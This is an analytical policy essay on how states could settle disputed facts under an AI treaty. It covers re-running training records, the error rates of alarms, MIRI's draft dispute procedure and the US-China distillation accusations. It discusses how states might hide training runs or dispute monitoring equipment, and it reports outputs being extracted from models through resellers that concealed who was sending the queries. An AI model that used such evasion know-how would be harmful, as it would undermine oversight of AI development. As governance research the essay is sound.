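An international body can reach a finding over the objections of the accused government and its allies. The finding gives other governments a basis for punishing it and preserves evidence. After Assad fell, the OPCW already had a list of suspicious sites and a team ready to continue its work. But neither the OPCW nor the IAEA could make the accused government accept what it found. Russia and China voted against the main resolutions in both cases, which suggests that both political ties and the evidence influenced the votes.

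The subject of the dispute mattered at least as much as the number of parties. The argument over Soviet tests was about how powerful the explosions were, and the two countries could set off another bomb and measure it together. Instruments could also identify uranium in Iran and sarin in Syria, but they couldn't establish why the uranium was there or make Assad's government admit who had dropped the sarin. They also couldn't settle what the Krasnoyarsk radar was for while Soviet officials kept giving a false explanation.

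The 9M729 dispute is a reason not to rely too much on this distinction. A missile's range is also a quantity, but the parties disagreed about past flights that nobody could repeat. Shared instruments are most likely to help when the parties can measure something new and agree in advance on what the result would mean. The parties must also want the answer. This lesson is plausible but not established, because only one of these disputes ended in clear success, and relations were improving at the time.

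Disputes over responsibility continue. In November 2026 Ukraine published an investigation concluding that Russia was using riot control agents on the battlefield, which the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids. In its *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, the British government said that the OPCW had confirmed the quality of Ukraine's methods, and called for the OPCW to independently identify those responsible as the next step.

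Sada El-Balad's *منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية قد تعلق أنشطتها في يناير 2027* (2026) reports that the OPCW could suspend its activities from 1 January 2027 because members have not paid their dues. The United States, the OPCW's largest contributor, owes about $17 million for 2026. The shortage threatens inspections in Syria and investigations in Ukraine.

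## What if states dispute the facts about a training run?

A training run can leave better evidence than a missile test. If the operator kept the code, data and snapshots, inspectors can repeat part of the run months later and check whether the results match, whereas nobody could repeat the flights of Russia's 9M729 missile. But governments could dispute at least six facts about a run, and repeating part of it would settle only some of them.

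| Disputed fact | Best evidence | Can both sides check it again? |
|---|---|---|
| Does the site exist? | Satellite images, chip sales records, informants | Only by visiting a suspected building, which cannot rule out a site elsewhere |
| How many chips does it hold? | A count | Yes, if the host lets inspectors in |
| Was the work training? | The operator's records, power readings | Yes, by re-running the records |
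| How large was the run? | Re-run samples and a total of the chips' time | Yes, within a margin of error |
| Was the state or a firm responsible? | Orders, payments, witnesses | No |
| Was the checking equipment sound? | Tests on known work | Partly, by repeating the check on other equipment |

If a state accused another government of having a hidden site, or of telling a company to break the limit, its evidence would come mostly from its own intelligence services.

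When inspectors re-run a model's answers, their results may not match the operator's even if the operator is honest, and this can start a dispute. Besides rounding differences between chips, Baker and colleagues list other causes. Models often pick words at random, so inspectors need the random numbers the operator used. In some models, the part that handles a question depends on which other questions arrive at the same moment, so inspectors have to replay the whole batch. Inspectors can solve both problems, but only if the operator recorded the necessary details at the time.

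The records must also still exist when someone makes an accusation. To protect privacy, Baker and colleagues suggest that operators might keep users' data for only a few days. A government that raised its concern a month later would have nothing to re-run. They estimate that storing the data for a month would add only about 0.01% to the cost of running the model. A treaty could therefore require longer storage and forbid deletion once a party had raised a concern.

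An accused government could blame the monitoring device. To prepare for this, a third party could test the device before any dispute, using a mix of permitted and forbidden jobs and not revealing which were which until the test was over. Both governments could observe the test and learn how often the device was wrong. They still could not rule out a hidden flaw that the device's designer might switch on later.

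Baker and colleagues propose a duty to report violations, which would help establish who was responsible. A cloud company and the government of the country where its chips are can probably notice a forbidden run on those chips before foreign inspectors do. Reporting the run would point to whoever carried it out, and failing to report it would suggest complicity. Both are weak evidence, since an innocent government may have missed the run, and a guilty one could report its own company once discovery looked likely.

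### Did Chinese developers copy American models?

The United States and China already dispute facts like these. On 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) alleges that the developers extracted billions of tokens from models such as Claude and GPT, often through resellers that hid who was sending the queries, and that they did so "likely with Chinese government awareness".

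China's commerce ministry replied the next day that the charge was groundless and had no legal basis. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry called distillation a common practice and said some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. It threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies, but also offered talks. AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation* reports that the foreign ministry urged the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears".

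The two governments disagree about less than this exchange suggests. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) uses more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents to show that Chinese developers train models on the output of American ones. In one case, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and used them to help train an Alibaba model. The ministry did not deny that Chinese companies use distillation. The governments still dispute how much of it took place, whether the companies gained access improperly, and whether the Chinese government knew.

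The governments also disagree about what is allowed, so they could accept every fact and still disagree about whether anyone had done wrong. Distillation is not illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use. National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* summarises the ministry's further complaint that American security agencies were intervening in ordinary commerce.

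Much of the evidence on the scale of distillation comes from the American companies. Anthropic said in September that it had observed nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains the performance of its Kimi K3 model. To test these claims, someone would have to compare Anthropic's logs with Moonshot's training data, and neither company has an obvious reason to show its records to the other.

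The dates in the agencies' account are also puzzling. They wrote that DeepSeek distilled several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. Their list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. The agencies may have meant a longer period and later versions of DeepSeek's models. The discrepancy does not disprove the charge, but if the two governments had examined the evidence together, Chinese experts could have asked about it before publication.

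A compute threshold would not help with this dispute. The agencies called DeepSeek's stated training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the true cost of the distilled data. States in a treaty could similarly disagree about whether to count the computation used to generate distilled data, but counting it would change little. If an American model uses 100 billion weights for each token, it needs about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP to produce 10 billion tokens. That is a fifth of the level at which monitoring would begin under MIRI's draft treaty.

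In February 2026 a senior American official also said that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow Nvidia to ship to China. The official thought the chips were probably in Inner Mongolia but would not say how the government got its information, according to Arab News. DeepSeek did not respond to questions. Inspectors might be able to test the claim by re-running part of the training, since rounding differences can be a clue to the type of chip. But they would need records from DeepSeek, and no agreement obliges it to provide them.

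No joint body exists to examine either charge. American officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. The Chinese side said it was open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments, a US official told Reuters. American companies have since made distillation harder, which has helped delay new models from Z.ai and Moonshot, according to people familiar with the matter. OpenAI and Anthropic could do this without settling the facts because they control access to their own models. Outsiders could not respond in the same way to a suspected training run in a secret data centre, because they would not control access to its chips.

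### How far should one alarm move a government?

Two governments can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Suppose an alarm catches 90% of violations but also goes off in 10% of cases without one. A government that thinks violations are 1% likely would expect 10 violations in 1,000 cases, nine of which set off the alarm, and 99 false alarms among the other 990. Only nine of the 108 alarms would be real, so after hearing one, that government should think a violation is about 8% likely.

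A more suspicious government that began at 30% would expect 270 real alarms and 70 false ones. It should now think a violation 79% likely. The general rule uses odds, meaning the probability of a violation divided by the probability of no violation:

odds after the alarm = odds before × (0.9 ÷ 0.1)

Each alarm therefore multiplies the odds by nine, provided its errors are independent of the others.

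| Belief before any alarm | After one | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 45% | 88% |
| 5% | 32% | 81% | 97% |
| 30% | 79% | 97% | 99.7% |

After one alarm, the trusting government and the suspicious one differ by 71 percentage points in how likely they think a violation is, but after three, both think it very likely. A treaty should therefore require several kinds of evidence before any severe response, and the parties should agree beforehand on how many.

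Those kinds of evidence must also fail for different reasons. If a fault that causes one false alarm also causes a second half the time, the second alarm raises a belief of 32% only to 46%, rather than the 81% it would reach if the alarms failed independently. Two power meters from the same factory might share a fault, but a power meter and a whistleblower probably would not.

Cutting false alarms also does more good than catching the last few violations. If the alarm caught every violation but kept its 10% false alarm rate, an alarm would raise the trusting government's estimate of the chance of a violation from 1% to only 9%. If it still caught 90% but went off falsely only 1% of the time, that estimate would rise to 48%. False alarms also use up inspectors' time. If 100 compliant sites each had one check a month, a 10% false alarm rate would produce 120 false alarms a year.

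Other governments cannot measure the error rate of secret intelligence, so they must estimate it. Suppose China thinks the United States would announce 90% of real violations but would also allege a violation in 45% of cases where there was none. An American accusation would then only double the odds China assigns to a violation, for example raising its estimated probability from 5% to just under 10%. The United States could therefore have excellent evidence and still persuade almost nobody if it kept that evidence secret.

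How sure a government needs to be depends on the cost of a mistake. Let C be the cost of acting against a party that has complied, and H the harm from failing to stop a real violation. If the action would stop the violation, it is worthwhile when the probability of a violation is above:

C ÷ (C + H)

If H is 100, an inspection that costs 10 is worthwhile when the probability that the charge is true exceeds 9%. The threshold is 23% for a temporary shutdown that costs 30, and 90% for an attack that costs 900. A government that initially put the probability at 5% would want an inspection and a shutdown after one alarm, but would wait for three before attacking. The suspicious government would attack after two. These costs are invented, and an attack on a nuclear power could be disastrous even if the charge were true.

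### When the accused sits on the council

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty, sets out a dispute procedure in Articles X to XII. A government with a concern notifies the accused government, the head of the treaty's technical body and the Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China. The accused government must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and explain itself within five days.

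If the explanation is unconvincing, the accuser can request a challenge inspection. Once the council approves, the host must open the site within 24 hours. Until it does, officials from a party may search people and vehicles leaving the site. Both the accuser and the accused must approve the inspectors. Each country can receive at most 20 challenge inspections a year, far too few to investigate 120 false alarms.

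If the council finds a violation, it can order more monitoring, require the violator to give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend protective actions, including sabotage and military strikes.

Suppose American analysts think a building in western China holds 100,000 undeclared H100s. China replies within five days that the building is a cryptocurrency mine. The United States asks for an inspection, but the council acts only by consensus, so China can block it. China could also reject every inspector the United States accepts. The council also could not find China in violation without China's agreement.

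The procedure fails in the same way if China accuses the United States of using a secret military data centre. American officials might block the inspection to protect unrelated secrets, and China could not tell this from cheating.

MIRI modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention but reversed the rule that a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. MIRI's version would work much better against a country without a council seat. If the United States and China both suspected Brazil, inspectors could be on site the next day, but Japan could not obtain an inspection in China unless China agreed.

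In the six days allowed for an explanation and access, 100,000 H100s could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twenty times the draft's limit. MIRI hopes the council will rule quickly enough for governments to wait for its decision before taking protective actions, but the draft sets no deadline for that decision.

If the council is deadlocked, Article XII lets any party with "credible evidence" take protective actions on its own. Except in an emergency, that party should first try sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must publicly state what it is attacking and when it will stop, and the other parties promise not to retaliate against a measured action. The council reviews the action afterwards, but the United States could veto a finding that its own strike on China was unjustified. A Chinese government that knew it had complied with the treaty would hardly treat the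 strike as legitimate.

So in the case that matters most, the procedure could go from a blocked inspection to an attack without anyone establishing the facts. MIRI would answer that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires, and that clear rules at least make the threat more predictable. That is fair, but the draft doesn't define "credible evidence", so a government that began at 30% might think one alarm was enough.

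Under MIRI's draft, any unauthorised AI development above the limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, so the accuser has to show what computation was run, but not its purpose. That would avoid a likely argument over purpose, of the kind that prolonged the Krasnoyarsk dispute.

The voting rule could be changed so that an inspection goes ahead at the request of either power, with no vote by the accused. Both powers might reject this rule, since each would have to open its own secret sites on demand. A weaker rule would let the host refuse but attach a consequence. Baker and colleagues point out that a treaty could make refusal a violation in its own right. Refusal is also evidence of cheating. If 90% of cheating governments would refuse but only 30% of honest ones would, a refusal raises the estimated probability of cheating from 32% to 59%.

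### Responding in steps

Baker and colleagues propose a more gradual response to ambiguous evidence. The inspecting side would first ask for clarification. It could then investigate the suspicious site or company more closely, for example by re-running more samples or interviewing more staff. The closer investigation would burden both sides, which gives operators a reason to keep their records in order.

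If doubts remained, the inspectors could ask for tests that reveal more than a pass or fail. A few kilobytes of extra output could show why a test failed, but might also leak an algorithm. More people could then examine the records, starting with the operator's own staff and, if necessary, ending with foreign inspectors reading the code.

In an emergency, the inspecting side could demand that the operator switch off some or all of its chips during the investigation. At $2 an hour per chip, a rental price Baker and colleagues use in another calculation, stopping 100,000 H100s for five days would cost $24 million. Stopping every AI chip in the United States for that long would cost about $3 billion, if the country has 72% of the world's 17.1 million H100-equivalents, compared with about $400 million for China. China could therefore use accusations to impose heavy costs on the United States,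 so a treaty would need to limit how often and how widely a party could demand a pause.

The last step is a partial penalty if the evidence remains ambiguous. It would deter a government from splitting one large violation into many small incidents, each with a plausible excuse.

Suppose the United States finds that a declared Chinese data centre used 3% more chip time than its records explain. China could agree to answer questions and re-run more samples without admitting anything, and a faulty log might be the cause. The steps work much less well for the building in western China. Inspectors cannot re-run samples from undeclared records, and switching off China's known chips would not stop hidden ones.

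Baker and colleagues do not settle who would order each step. If the United States and China inspected each other, a "demand" for a pause would be a request that the other could refuse. The two countries could reduce this problem by writing the steps into the treaty, so that an unexplained gap above an agreed size would automatically trigger more sampling, and a larger gap would trigger a short pause at that site.

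### A commission, a council or a panel of engineers

A two-state commission could begin work within hours and keep both sides' secrets, but, like the commissions of past arms treaties, it could not break a tie. The Chengdu talks show the likely result when officials disagree about both the facts and the rule. A commission could still work out a remedy privately, and regular contact would help in a crisis. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that in 1999 American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after US aircraft accidentally bombed China's embassy in Belgrade.

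An international council that decided by majority could reach a finding against the United States or China if both had agreed to give up their vetoes. Its members would include countries that neither government could easily dismiss as its rival's agents. But many would depend on one of the two for chips or trade, and members would often have to judge evidence they were not allowed to see. A vote on whether Beijing knew about distillation, for instance, would depend on how much each member trusted American intelligence.

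A joint technical panel would have a narrower task. American and Chinese engineers, perhaps with a few from countries both governments accept, would count chips, re-run records and test equipment. Either government could start an investigation without a vote, and the operator would have to preserve its records from then on. The panel would report a measurement and its margin of error, and the governments would decide whether the result was a violation. If the engineers disagreed, they could repeat the test on a fresh sample and publish both results.

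Such a panel could examine part of the copying dispute. Anthropic's logs and Moonshot's training data could go into a sealed computer that output only how much they overlapped. The panel could not establish whether Chinese officials knew about any copying, or decide whether companies should be free to distil one another's models.

The United States and China would probably do best to send disputes over anything they can measure to a technical panel and the rest to a commission. Other countries would have good reason to want a council as well, in case the two powers agreed to overlook each other's violations. A suspected hidden site would remain the hardest case, because no panel can measure what is inside a building that the host country refuses to open.
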